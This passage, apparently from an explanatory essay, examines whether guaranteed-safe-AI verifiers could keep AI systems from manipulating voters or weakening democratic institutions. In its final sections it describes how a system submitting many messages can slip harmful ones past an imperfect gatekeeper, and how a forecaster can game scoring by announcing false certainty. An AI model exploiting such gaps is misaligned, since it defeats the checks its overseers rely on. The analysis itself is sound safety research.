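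The limit can even require an assistant to take sides. Suppose the world model predicts that one party would lower the index by 0.1 if it won. An assistant answers voters' questions about the parties accurately and evenly, and this happens to raise that party's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. The probability that the deployment causes a fall of more than 0.05 is then at least 0.02, so the assistant fails. For the assistant to pass, its developer would have to make it less helpful to voters leaning towards that party. Some people would accept this to protect democracy, but many others would see it as the kind of interference the specification was supposed to prevent.

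### Feeds ranked for democratic attitudes

Researchers have come closer to a working system by measuring something much narrower than a country's democracy. *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (Jia, Lam et al., 2023) scores social media posts for anti-democratic attitudes, a concept from political science. The concept has eight parts, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and support for partisan violence. Social scientists already had survey questions and coding instructions for these, which the researchers could turn into prompts for a language model.

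They first had people score the posts by hand and showed different versions of a feed to 1,380 American partisans. Moving high-scoring posts down the feed reduced hostility to the other party by 0.25 standard deviations, and removing them reduced it by 0.20, without making the feed less engaging. An effect of 0.25 means the average person in the treated group was less hostile than about 60 percent of the comparison group. The language model's scores correlated at 0.75 with the human ones. When they used the model's scores to rank the feed for another 558 people, the effect was again 0.25.

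Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025, *Science*) tested the method on real feeds. They recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign to install a browser extension. For ten days, the extension intercepted each person's feed, had a language model score the political posts and reordered them, so the researchers didn't need the platform's permission. Some participants saw fewer posts with anti-democratic attitudes and partisan hostility, and others saw more. Those who saw fewer felt warmer towards the other party by a little over 2 points on a 100-point scale, and those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount. The researchers detected no difference in this effect between Democrats and Republicans.

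These experiments solve the attribution and baseline problems that defeat the index. Feeds were assigned at random, so the people with the ordinary feed show what would have happened otherwise. Because the score is explicit, critics can also read the prompt and object to it, for instance if it marks down a post that accurately reports a politician's attack on the courts.

The researchers, though, mostly measured how people feel about the other party. Voelkel and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2023 that treatments that reduced hostility toward the other party did not reliably reduce support for undemocratic practices. Giving democratic attitudes some weight in a ranking system's objective also guarantees nothing, because the system can still show a harmful post if enough people are likely to click on it. A platform's owner could even reverse the score to show people more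 hostility, as the researchers did with some participants.

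## What a world model of society would have to represent

The feed experiments had a comparison group. A gatekeeper can't wait for such a comparison, because it has to pass or block a message before anyone reads it. It needs a world model that predicts what people will do after reading the message and what they would do without reading it.

Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model describe the world in enough detail to express the specification. It may leave out everything else, and its predictions may be rough. A modeller can therefore work backwards from the specification. If the specification mentions what a voter believes, the model needs variables for her belief and for whatever the AI system could use to change it.

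### From a message to a vote

Suppose an assistant tells a voter that a proposed tax will cost her £400 a year. To judge whether this manipulated her, the model must represent her belief about the tax before and after the conversation, and the true cost to someone in her position. If manipulation depends on how beliefs change, the model must also represent how hers changed, for instance whether she checked the figure or was too alarmed to. If manipulation also depends on harm, the model must represent what she wants. Voting theory takes preferences as given, but the modeller can't, because conversation can change them too.

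Her history also matters. The £400 figure may shock someone new to the tax but bore someone who has heard about it ten times. After a year of good advice on recipes and tax returns, she may trust the assistant on politics more than a participant does after talking to it for nine minutes in an experiment.

She also has friends. Suppose each person who changes their vote leads r other people, on average, to change theirs, where r is below 1. If the assistant changes k votes directly, the total is

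k × (1 + r + r² + …) = k/(1 − r)

With r at 0.3, 1,000 direct changes become about 1,430, and with r at 0.9 they become 10,000. Most of those 10,000 people never used the assistant, so a model that covers only its users would miss them. Newspapers and broadcasters can carry a claim much further in a single day, and they choose what to carry. The model would also have to predict whether the other party answers the claim with an advertisement.

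### Rules and the expectation that others will follow them

Democratic institutions depend on thousands of officials who count votes, publish results and obey courts. Written rules require this, but many officials also consider what their colleagues will do. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) models people who weigh what they would gain by breaking a norm against the shame or guilt they would feel. "Trackers" follow the norm if they expect enough others to follow it. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect from others, like a voter who stays at home because she expects high turnout.

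Suppose a court orders 100 officials to publish an election result that the government dislikes. Ten will obey whatever happens. The other 90 will obey only if they expect more than half of the officials to do so. If everyone expects 80 to obey, all 100 do. If everyone expects 40 to obey, only ten do. The law and the officials' values are the same in both cases. An AI system that spread a rumour that officials no longer obey the court could therefore make the rumour true. To foresee this, the world model would have to represent what officials expect of one another, which they may never have said aloud.

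Expectations also affect whether people keep the rules for making decisions. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) studies "self-maintaining" voting rules, which people with given beliefs would keep if they could use the rule to vote on replacing it. For example, a group that expects to win most future votes has reason to keep simple majority rule, but it may prefer a two-thirds requirement if it comes to expect to lose most of them. An assistant that changes people's expectations about future votes might therefore change which voting rule they would keep.

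The model would also have to predict how courts interpret the law. In 2019 the British prime minister had Parliament suspended for five weeks. The High Court in London held that judges could not rule on the matter. Less than two weeks later, with the law unchanged, eleven Supreme Court justices held unanimously that the suspension was unlawful. A model could list every plausible reading of a law, and the assistant could be restricted to helping with acts that are lawful under all of them. But in most cases that reach a supreme court, both sides have a plausible reading, so the assistant would have to refuse to help in the disputes that matter most to a constitution.

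### Groups and other AI systems

A model that followed every citizen, minister and judge separately would be enormous, so modellers will want to treat a party or a country as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) works out when this is legitimate. It defines an agent as something that responds rationally to a goal in every situation the model allows. A group can count as one agent if a simple model with a single decision-maker gives the same predictions as the detailed model, including predictions about what happens when somebody intervenes.

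To illustrate, the researchers simulated five countries with 1,000 citizens in total. Each country votes on how much to pollute, and each citizen has their own view of the benefits of polluting and the damage from the world's total pollution. They then changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax or a campaign might, and tried to predict the new pollution levels by treating each country as one agent. For comparison, they calculated the error from predicting that nothing would change.

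| How each country decides | Error when each country is one agent | Error when predicting no change |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens pay for the cost their vote imposes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| The median proposal wins | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, drawn at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Under either of the first two voting rules, it makes sense to say that a country wants something, but under the random rule, predicting no change works slightly better. Jørgensen and colleagues chose the set-up for simplicity, not realism, but it reveals a difficulty in modelling democracy. A model that treats a parliament as one agent may stop working once an AI system helps to rewrite the parliament's procedures, and a specification about democratic institutions is supposed to cover such changes.

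AI systems can also combine into one agent. In a common type of reinforcement learner, an "actor" chooses actions and a "critic" predicts how much reward each will bring. The actor is trained to choose actions the critic rates highly, and the critic is trained to predict accurately. If an auditor applies Everitt and colleagues' path test to each part separately, neither appears to have an incentive to influence the world. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the pair can be modelled as a single agent that maximises the reward, which explains why the pair does have such an incentive. An auditor who certified several companies' assistants one at a time could likewise miss an incentive that the assistants have in combination.

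They also prove that, under certain conditions, parts that never adjust to one another can't form an agent in any interesting sense. Few AI products would fit that description, because developers keep retraining them on data that the other products have affected. The world model would also need to include ordinary contact between systems. A voter's assistant might shorten a message before she sees it, or warn her about it. By election day, she may be using a model that didn't exist when the verifier ran.

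### Forecasts that change what they forecast

A model that represented all this could forecast elections, and people react to forecasts. The developers couldn't easily keep the forecasts secret, because under guaranteed safe AI, outsiders should be able to audit the world model.

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern concluded that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible. As *Performative Prediction* (2023) summarises his argument, a forecast with enough authority and reach changes economic activity, and therefore the outcome it was meant to predict. Two replies appeared in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani considered prices in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon considered elections, where some voters rally to the likely winner (the bandwagon effect) and others to the likely loser (the underdog effect).

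Suppose a candidate would get 50 percent of the vote if nobody published a forecast, and that a published forecast p leads to a vote share of

R(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p

Suppose a candidate's vote share equals 0.3 plus half the share a pollster forecasts for her. If the pollster publishes 0.5, she gets 0.55, and if the pollster publishes 0.55, she gets 0.575. To be right, the pollster has to account for the forecast's own effect and publish 0.6, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

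Such a forecast exists whenever R is continuous and vote shares stay between 0 and 1. The result can't be below the forecast at p = 0 or above it at p = 1. The gap between them changes continuously as p rises from 0 to 1, so it must be zero somewhere. Simon, as well as Grunberg and Modigliani, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which extends this argument to forecasts of many quantities at once.

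The proof refutes Morgenstern's claim of impossibility, but, as Palacio-Vera points out, the forecaster still has to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast. If voters in the example react only half as strongly, the result is 0.4 + 0.25p, and the correct forecast drops from 0.6 to about 0.53. If the response jumps, a correct forecast may not exist. Suppose a candidate's supporters relax when the forecast gives her at least half the vote, so that she gets 45 percent, and turn out in force when it gives her less, so that she gets 55 percent. Every possible forecast is then wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) calls this the prophet's dilemma. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) showed that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may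 not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

For a safety specification, though, a correct forecast can be as troubling as a wrong one. In the first example, the candidate would have tied without a forecast. A pollster who publishes a forecast of 0.6 gives her a 20-point victory, and the forecast turns out to be perfectly accurate.

With a different response curve, the forecaster can choose the winner. Suppose the candidate gets 40 percent of the vote if the forecast is below 45 percent, because her supporters give up, and 60 percent if it is above 55 percent, because undecided voters join her. Between these points, her share rises steadily from 40 to 60 percent. Three forecasts would now come true if published: 40, 50 and 60 percent. The forecaster can make her lose by publishing 40 percent or win by publishing 60 percent, and the forecast will be accurate either way.

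A forecaster doesn't need political motives to exploit this. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) notes that a predictor scored against what actually happens can, in principle, improve its score by picking whichever self-fulfilling answer suits it. It can gain even where there is only one such answer. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) models an event whose chance drifts towards the forecast:

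new chance = α × forecast + (1 − α) × original chance

If α is 0.5 and a candidate's original chance of winning is 0.6, a forecast of p changes her chance to 0.3 + 0.5p, the same formula as before. A standard penalty for forecasters is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0. An honest forecast of 0.6 has an average penalty of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. A forecast of 1 raises her chance to 0.8 and has an average penalty of 0.2 × 1² = 0.20. The forecaster gets a lower average penalty by falsely announcing certain victory, because the announcement makes the election more predictable.

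Since 2020, computer scientists have studied these effects under the name "performative prediction". *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which predictions change what people do, and what they do becomes the data for training the next model. A forecast is performatively stable if it is still the best forecast for the data it produces, and performatively optimal if it has the lowest penalty once its own effects are included. In the example, 0.6 is stable and 1 is optimal. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) develops ways to find predictors that shape social outcomes and still predict them rigorously, without assuming that outcomes respond smoothly to predictions. These methods help with accuracy, but a specification about elections also limits how far the predictor may shape them.

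The same paper connects the problem to the Lucas critique, which changed macroeconomics after 1976. Economists had used relationships estimated from past data to predict the effects of new policies. Robert Lucas objected that people adjust their expectations when a policy changes, so the old relationships may no longer hold. A safety guarantee is also a policy. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot changes 1 percent of its users' votes, and a regulator certifies it as safe based on this figure. If certification makes users trust the chatbot more, the chatbot may then change 2 percent of their votes.

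It is uncertain how much forecasts affect real elections. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) explains that donors, journalists and campaign staff respond to polls, debates and each other as well as to prediction market prices, so researchers would need something like a natural experiment to isolate the effect of prices. That effect could be small in most races.

Forecasters can also limit the problem by publishing conditional forecasts, as climate scientists do when they predict temperatures for several levels of pollution. A pollster could give a vote share for each level of turnout. If the forecasts affect the vote only through turnout, they can all remain correct after publication. But only one level of turnout will occur, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Another option is to answer with a set of values, so that the predictor can't pick the one that suits it, but it is hard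 to design a score that rewards giving the right set.

### The dilemma of leaving behaviour open

Dalrymple and colleagues don't expect anyone to predict all this accurately. They propose to model human behaviour nondeterministically and to accept weaker models for the social parts of a system than for its machinery. The results then depend largely on how many possible reactions the modeller allows each person.

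In a hypothetical election with a million voters, candidate A would beat candidate B by 510,000 votes to 490,000 without an AI assistant. The assistant talks to 100,000 people, many of whom support A. If the world model places no limits on how they might react, it includes a possible outcome in which 10,000 of A's supporters switch to B and the election is tied. This is true even if the assistant only tells people when their polling station opens. The verifier therefore can't prove any output harmless and must reject everything the assistant might say.

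Suppose the modeller assumes instead that at most 1 percent of these people will switch. That is 1,000 voters. Each switch takes one vote from A and gives one to B, so the lead falls by 2,000, to 18,000, and the verifier can prove that A still wins. In general, if an assistant talks to n people and at most a share c of them switch, the result is safe as long as

2 × c × n < lead

With a lead of only 1,000, the same assumption allows B to win by 1,000.

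The proof depends on the 1 percent, which is an empirical guess. Persuasion experiments measure average effects for the models and people they test, but a sound proof needs a maximum that holds for every message the assistant might send. The guess must also cover people who never talk to the assistant. If every switch leads to 0.9 further switches on average, the initial 1,000 grow to a total of 10,000, and the election is tied.

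Nobody knows the lead in advance, either. Suppose the best forecast is a lead of 20,000 votes with a standard deviation of 30,000, or 3 percentage points, and that errors follow a normal distribution. There is then about a 4 percent chance that the true lead is below 2,000, whichever candidate is ahead, and so small enough for 1,000 switched votes to change the result. A verifier that must assume the worst about those switches can't put the risk below 4 percent, while ARIA's example allows one in ten thousand. To meet that limit under the same forecast, the modeller would have to show that the assistant switches no more than two or three votes.

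### Critics and defenders

The election shows why many critics doubt that guaranteed safe AI can deal with the threats people fear most. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate the objection that the world is too complex to model and offer three replies. A world model can include its own uncertainty, so that a poor model yields a weak guarantee instead of a false one. Most of the frightening scenarios involve AI systems that reliably carry out complicated plans, which would be possible only if someone or something could predict the world well enough. And every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

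The second reply is weaker for manipulation than for, say, a plot to take over factories, because a manipulator needs only one approach that works on one person, and can adjust as it goes, while a verifier has to rule out every approach for everybody in advance. The third reply is correct that testing also rests on assumptions, such as that future users will resemble the test subjects. But people who only test a system don't usually promise a failure rate of one in ten thousand for a whole society.

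Critics add that existing proofs cover much less than these proposals need. Engineers used formal verification to check software on the Perseverance lander, but they didn't prove that it would land safely on Mars. A chatbot is even harder to verify because the user might post its answer online, put it in a speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller doesn't know whose mind to model. Misinformation is also hard to specify, since a genuine photograph can mislead people when shown out of context.

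Defenders reply that a model can be accurate without being exact. An engineer can prove that a machine stays below 50 degrees without predicting its exact temperature. Researchers trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that replaced the soft rubber of the bat with a few springs, and the robot went on to win 13 of its 29 matches against people. Biologists might be able to show that a virus can't infect people by checking that none of its proteins could get it into a human cell, without simulating a human body. This test would err on the side of caution, wrongly rejecting some useful gene therapies.

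The defenders had said that their approach was meant for AI systems that may be able to model and exploit human psychology. One sceptic then asked how anybody would produce such a sound over-approximation of human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it. The virus example works because a virus has to enter a cell to do harm, and biologists can study that step. Nobody has identified a comparable step that every manipulative message must go through and no harmless message does.

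The defenders concede much of this. They recommend the approach for fields with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as electricity grids and supply chains. They consider it less suitable where the result depends on individuals' actions, unless something like the law of large numbers makes those actions predictable in aggregate. They don't think it is a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify safety formally. To guard against dangerously persuasive systems, they mainly propose keeping them away from people and using them only to solve problems with checkable answers.

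The exception for large numbers does not cover the election, despite its million voters, because averaging over many people cancels out their individual quirks but not a cause that affects them all. The 100,000 people use the same assistant, which may make the same mistake in every conversation, and they follow the same news. If each independently had a 0.5 percent chance of switching, about 500 would switch, with a standard deviation of 22, and the chance of more than 1,000 switches would be negligible. But if an error in one update raised everyone's chance to 5 percent, about 5,000 would switch.

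Defenders want to compare incoming data with the world model while the system runs, and to switch to a backup controller when the two disagree. The proof is about the model, and the monitor checks whether the model is right, so critics who say a real guarantee should need no monitor seem mistaken. Monitoring would help less with an election than with a power grid, however. Grid sensors detect faults within seconds, and a backup controller can then restore the voltage. The best evidence of how people voted isn't available until election night, and a backup controller can't restore the opinions they would otherwise have had.

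Critics also doubted that AI would help with the modelling in time. Defenders expected AI assistants to draft models and search for counterexamples, leaving the auditing to people. AI progress since then supports the defenders' view of how much work AI can do. But a model of voters lacks, among other things, data on what people would have done without a message, and extra labour alone can't supply that.

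### What ARIA chose to model

The applications that ARIA's programme chose show where its directors thought world models were feasible. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis required the subject of an early demonstration to be "known in principle", which ruled out fields without a solid scientific consensus or where measurement is the main difficulty. The subject also had to be "predictable in principle", meaning small differences in starting conditions don't swamp the result.

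Elections do badly on both counts. Political scientists still disagree about whether the world has become less democratic, as the dispute over expert scores shows. Small differences can also decide an election. In 2000, George W. Bush won the presidency by carrying Florida by 537 votes out of about six million.

The thesis also requires either unbiased data or a plan for dealing with bias. In a footnote, it warns that even a fully transparent model of crime or social outcomes can contain bias that is hard to notice, both in its numbers and in its structure. For example, a modeller who uses arrests to measure crime will find more crime wherever the police patrol more. In a model of turnout with no variable for intimidation, everyone who stays at home appears to have chosen to, and an auditor could read every line of the model without noticing the omission.

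The programme planned to model people in some settings. For example, it would link models of epidemics and power grids, so that a lockdown in one would change the demand for electricity in the other. This requires forecasting how much power people use at home, which meters record, but not modelling what they believe. The gatekeeper was meant for uses where reliability matters, which the thesis places "beyond entertainment, media, advertising, and sales", industries where much persuasion takes place.

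In November 2025 the programme moved further from modelling society. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple wrote that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. ARIA therefore expected ordinary AI progress to deliver many of the abilities it had wanted from a dedicated machine-learning team, and cancelled its plan to fund one. Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating the programme's modelling and proof tools was a formally verified firewall to protect connections between power stations, water systems and air traffic controllers. He chose information technology partly because results come faster there and he now expected AI to change society sooner.

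Ammann's thesis of May 2026 has a longer list of possible applications, which includes operating systems, processors, medical devices, transport, vaccine supply, epidemics and the weather, but not elections, persuasion or political institutions. The programme ends in 2027 and needs results by then, so the omission doesn't prove that these are impossible to model. Ammann does treat institutions as a question of governance, and asks how they can absorb the new tools without losing the channels through which people hold them accountable.

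Ammann's closest example to a model of society is macroeconomics, one of several sciences whose models the programme hopes to make easier to audit. For such fields, Ammann suggests that the aim of verification may have to shift "from correctness to consistency". A consistent model doesn't contradict itself, but it can still be wrong. In the invented election, a model in which at most 1 percent of the assistant's users switch and a model in which 10 percent do are both consistent. The assistant passes under the first, but the second allows a tie.

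## How well society can be predicted and simulated

Two models of an electorate can both be consistent, so we need evidence to tell which is right. Social scientists have tested how well they can predict people's lives, survey answers and reactions to experiments. They predict some of these much better than others, and a model that gets a population's average right may still be wrong about most of its members.

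### Predicting individual lives

In the Fragile Families Challenge, 160 teams competed to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, for children born in large American cities around 2000. The teams used thousands of facts from repeated surveys of the families between the child's birth and age nine. According to *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), the best predictions were not very accurate and only slightly better than those of a simple benchmark model. The size of the errors depended strongly on the family and only weakly on the method.

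For grades, the best entry had an R² of 0.19. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone, and 1 for a perfect model. At 0.19, the typical error is only about 10 percent smaller than if the team had predicted the average grade for every child.

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split the expected squared error into two parts:

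E[(Y − f(X))²] = E[Var(Y | X)] + E[(f(X) − E[Y | X])²]

Y is a child's grade average, X is everything the surveys recorded about the child, and f(X) is the prediction. The first part, irreducible error, is how much grades vary among children with identical records. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from those children's average. Suppose half of the children with a certain record get 2.0 and half get 4.0. The best prediction is 3.0, which is off by one point for every child. A prediction of 3.5 raises the mean squared error from 1 to 1.25, and a better algorithm could remove only the extra 0.25.

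To find out where the irreducible error comes from, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families, choosing many whose children had done much better or worse than predicted. In two cases, the cause was something no survey at age nine could have recorded. A girl the researchers call Bella had a happy childhood, but after the age-nine survey her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. A boy with a predicted grade average of 3.15 got 1.75 because he spent that term attending online school from the basement, where he often played video games.

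Grades might have been unusually hard to predict, so Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, used the same surveys to predict 484 outcomes, training up to 15,160 models for each. The median R² was 0.03, and for 31 percent of outcomes the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. Height was among the most predictable outcomes, with an R² of 0.62. For the median outcome, the chosen model's R² was only 0.01 higher than that of a regression on a single variable.

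The models in that study learned from only about 2,000 families. In a Dutch competition to predict who would have a child within three years, researchers could use government records on about 4 million people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model correctly identified 64 percent of the people who had a child, and that 55 percent of the people it predicted would have a child did. This gives an F1 score, which combines the two percentages, of 0.59 out of 1. More data would hardly have helped, since the gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people.

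A model based on a separate survey of 1,382 people scored higher, at 0.76, partly because births were more common in the survey sample. A model that used only people's stated plans to have children scored 0.64. Sivak and colleagues estimate that even an ideal survey-based model would score between 0.86 and 0.94, because conception and pregnancy depend partly on chance. A modeller of elections might likewise learn more by asking voters what they intend than by collecting records about them, but a conversation with an assistant can change those intentions.

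A world model could be poor at predicting lives and still be good at predicting what an AI system changes in them, so these results are less of a problem for guaranteed safe AI than they may appear. ARIA's specification compares two courses of events that share the same unknown facts. Bella's father dies in both, so his death doesn't count as an effect of the AI system. Similarly, a drug trial can show that a drug saves lives even if no one can predict which patients will die.

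### Simulating people with language models

Language models can also be used to simulate the people in a world model. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 US adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a standard survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. In the latest version of the study, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 then answered in the role of each person, without seeing that person's answers to the questions being tested.

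| Basis for the prediction | Survey answers matched | Average error in the games (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| The sample's most common answer, or its average choice | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Demographic details | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| The same person two weeks earlier | 79.5% | 0.21 |

People don't give all the same answers two weeks later, so 79.5 percent is a more sensible target for a simulation than 100 percent. The richest simulation closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and that target. The interviews helped predict people's survey answers, but in the games with money, the simulation did no better than predicting the average choice for everyone.

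The simulated participants' attitudes were also more closely correlated with their political ideology than real participants' attitudes were. The average correlation was 0.26 for real participants, 0.38 in the richest simulation, and 0.57 in the simulation that used only demographic details. An electorate simulated this way would contain too few people with mixed views, and they may be the ones whose votes an assistant could most easily change.

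Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built "digital twins" of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave the people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes. The twins' average accuracy was 74.8 percent, compared with 73.4 percent for a language model given no information about the person and 62.9 percent for random answers. Across people, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20, and it was lower for political questions.

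Peng and colleagues mainly used an older model, GPT-4.1, but switching to newer models did not improve the results. The choice of questions may explain more of the difference, since Peng and colleagues wrote many new ones while Park and colleagues used standard survey items. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about personality tests. In many set-ups, the models had a low average error because they stayed close to what is typical of the population, but they captured little about the individual.

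Groups are easier to predict than individuals. Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, simulated members of a Dutch survey panel from their earlier answers. This brought the overall distribution of simulated answers closer to the real one, but the simulations remained limited at predicting individuals and failed to reproduce how people's answers related to one another.

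In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, Imam (2026) tested how well AI models predict the way age groups, regions and other groups in about 40 European countries differ from their national average. Imam, who sells a product based on the work, trained a model on published survey results and compared it with general-purpose models. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate on new questions, with an error of 3.3 percent, meaning that this share of a group's answers would have had to move to another option to match the real result. On a set of recent surveys with mostly familiar questions, the general-purpose models had errors of 3.7 to 3.9 percent. Assuming that each group still differed from the average as it had last time was nearly as accurate, with an error of 4.1 percent. Most of what these models predict well is therefore continuity, whereas a formal specification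 of non-manipulation and the preservation of democratic institutions is about change.

### Predicting what an intervention will do

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments with 476 measured effects. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, as high as human forecasters achieved or higher. A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects well, not that it got their size right. In five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated, even their best simulation exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9, despite a correlation of 0.92.

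Newer models also predict the size of effects well when they forecast them directly instead of simulating people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, whose results came out after the models' training data ended. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, or about 5 points on a test where scores have a standard deviation of 100. Its mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect.

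The models' uncertainty estimates were also roughly accurate. Vivalt asked for ranges that should contain the result 80 percent of the time. For five of the six models, the ranges contained it between 75 and 83 percent of the time, and predictions with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. This is the strongest evidence that AI could supply useful parts of a world model of society. But a researcher had specified the treatment, participants and outcome of each trial in advance, and a gatekeeper would also have to foresee effects that nobody had thought to list.

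Simulating people realistically is not evidence that a model can predict how an intervention will affect them. In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) used three small language models to simulate 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment with 11 interventions about climate change. The models' predictions of individual answers were off by 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, nearly as good as regressions fitted to real data, which were off by 23 to 24. But their estimates of the interventions' average effects were off by about 9 points, twice as much as the regressions' estimates. Across countries, errors in predicting individual answers were almost unrelated to errors in estimating average effects, with a correlation of 0.10.

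The simulated people's actions also matched their beliefs too closely. Belief in climate change and action against it correlated at 0.11 among the real participants and 0.39 among the simulated ones. The models in this study are old, and Vivalt's results suggest that newer ones would do better. The difference between belief and action still matters for persuasion, because the AI systems that changed British adults' opinions most were not the ones that got the most petition signatures.

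A model may also reproduce a famous result without being able to predict a new one. People tend to stick with a preselected option. Peng and colleagues' twins showed this effect strongly in a classic experiment but not in a newly designed one, probably because the classic result was in the language model's training data.

Predictions can differ widely when there is no experiment to check them, as in Imam's simulation of a planned metro closure. A conventional formula predicted that 9.3 percent of affected passengers would change their behaviour. Imam's model predicted 11.8 percent when it started from that formula and 45 percent without it. We don't yet know which figure is closest because the closure hasn't happened.

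### A simulated parliament

*Democracy-in-Silico* (Srinivasan and Patapati, 2025) simulates a whole political system with 17 AI agents, who play ten citizens, four legislators, a prime minister, the media and a mediator. Each has an invented life story with traumas and secret aims. Over ten legislative sessions they face a budget crisis and a water shortage, and a program scans what they say for signs of power-seeking, such as proposals to ban the opposition from a debate.

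With weak rules and unmoderated debate, the power-seeking score averaged 1.85. A charter of principles lowered it to 0.92, and adding an AI mediator lowered it further to 0.45. Srinivasan and Patapati conclude that good institutions restrain the agents.

But the charter is a set of instructions in the agents' prompts to include minorities and put public welfare first. Language models usually follow instructions, so a lower score may show little more than obedience, whereas some real politicians break the constitutions they swear to uphold. The program also scores what agents say, so an agent that weakened a court while speaking respectfully of it could get a good score. Srinivasan and Patapati acknowledge that the score can miss strategic manipulation and that they ran few simulations. They don't compare the results with any real country, which would be necessary before relying on the simulation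 to predict how a new law would affect a parliament.

### Forecasting political events

AI also forecasts real political events well. Vivalt writes that AI has been doing better than people at geopolitical forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose analysis Vivalt cites, was more cautious. It wrote in July 2026 that AI models had "likely reached parity" with superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) on the benchmark ForecastBench.

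Results like these combine many kinds of question, so a good overall score may not mean much for rare events such as democratic collapse. One-year falls larger than the American one in 2025 make up only 0.64 percent of V-Dem's data. If that rate stays the same, a forecaster who gives every country a 0.64 percent chance of such a fall each year will be perfectly calibrated, meaning that events happen as often as the forecaster predicts. But these forecasts don't identify any country as in danger.

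Suppose a much better forecaster correctly sees that ten of V-Dem's 179 countries have a 6 percent chance and the rest about 0.32 percent. The Brier score, which is the average squared error of the forecasts, is 0.0064 for the first forecaster and 0.0062 for the second. With only about one such fall a year worldwide, it would take roughly 30 years to tell the two apart with any confidence. A developer testing whether a world model can predict backsliding would have to wait about as long, or use past cases that may be in its training data.

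### From a forecast to a bound

A finance ministry can use forecasts that are right on average, but a verifier needs a limit that almost always holds. Vivalt's ranges are meant to miss one result in five, while ARIA's example allows a risk of one in ten thousand. Researchers could easily ask the model for wider ranges, but these would be hard to check because the 862 questions came from only 21 papers, and a few papers accounted for much of the error. Even if a model's ranges had held in all 21 papers, and each paper counted as an independent test, the true failure rate could still be as high as 13 percent at the 95 percent confidence level.

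The forecasts also came from trials that researchers had chosen for their own reasons, whereas an AI system might search for the cases that its world model gets wrong, or favour them without intending to. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of models used mainly in robots and vehicles, warns that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically.

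Suppose a gatekeeper blocks any message that it predicts will shift voters by more than 1 point. Its prediction errors average zero, are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 point, and are independent across messages. A message that would shift voters by 3 points has a 2.3 percent chance of passing. But if a system submits 100 such messages, there is a 90 percent chance that at least one will pass.

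The gatekeeper can use a safety margin. To keep the chance of passing any harmful message below one in ten thousand when the system may try 1,000, it would have to set its threshold 5.2 standard deviations below the limit. It would then pass only messages predicted to shift voters at least 4.2 points in the opposite direction, which is absurd. If its prediction errors were a tenth as large, the margin would be a manageable 0.52 points. Better prediction therefore helps, but the calculation also assumes that the errors are normally distributed even far out in the tails, where data are scarce.

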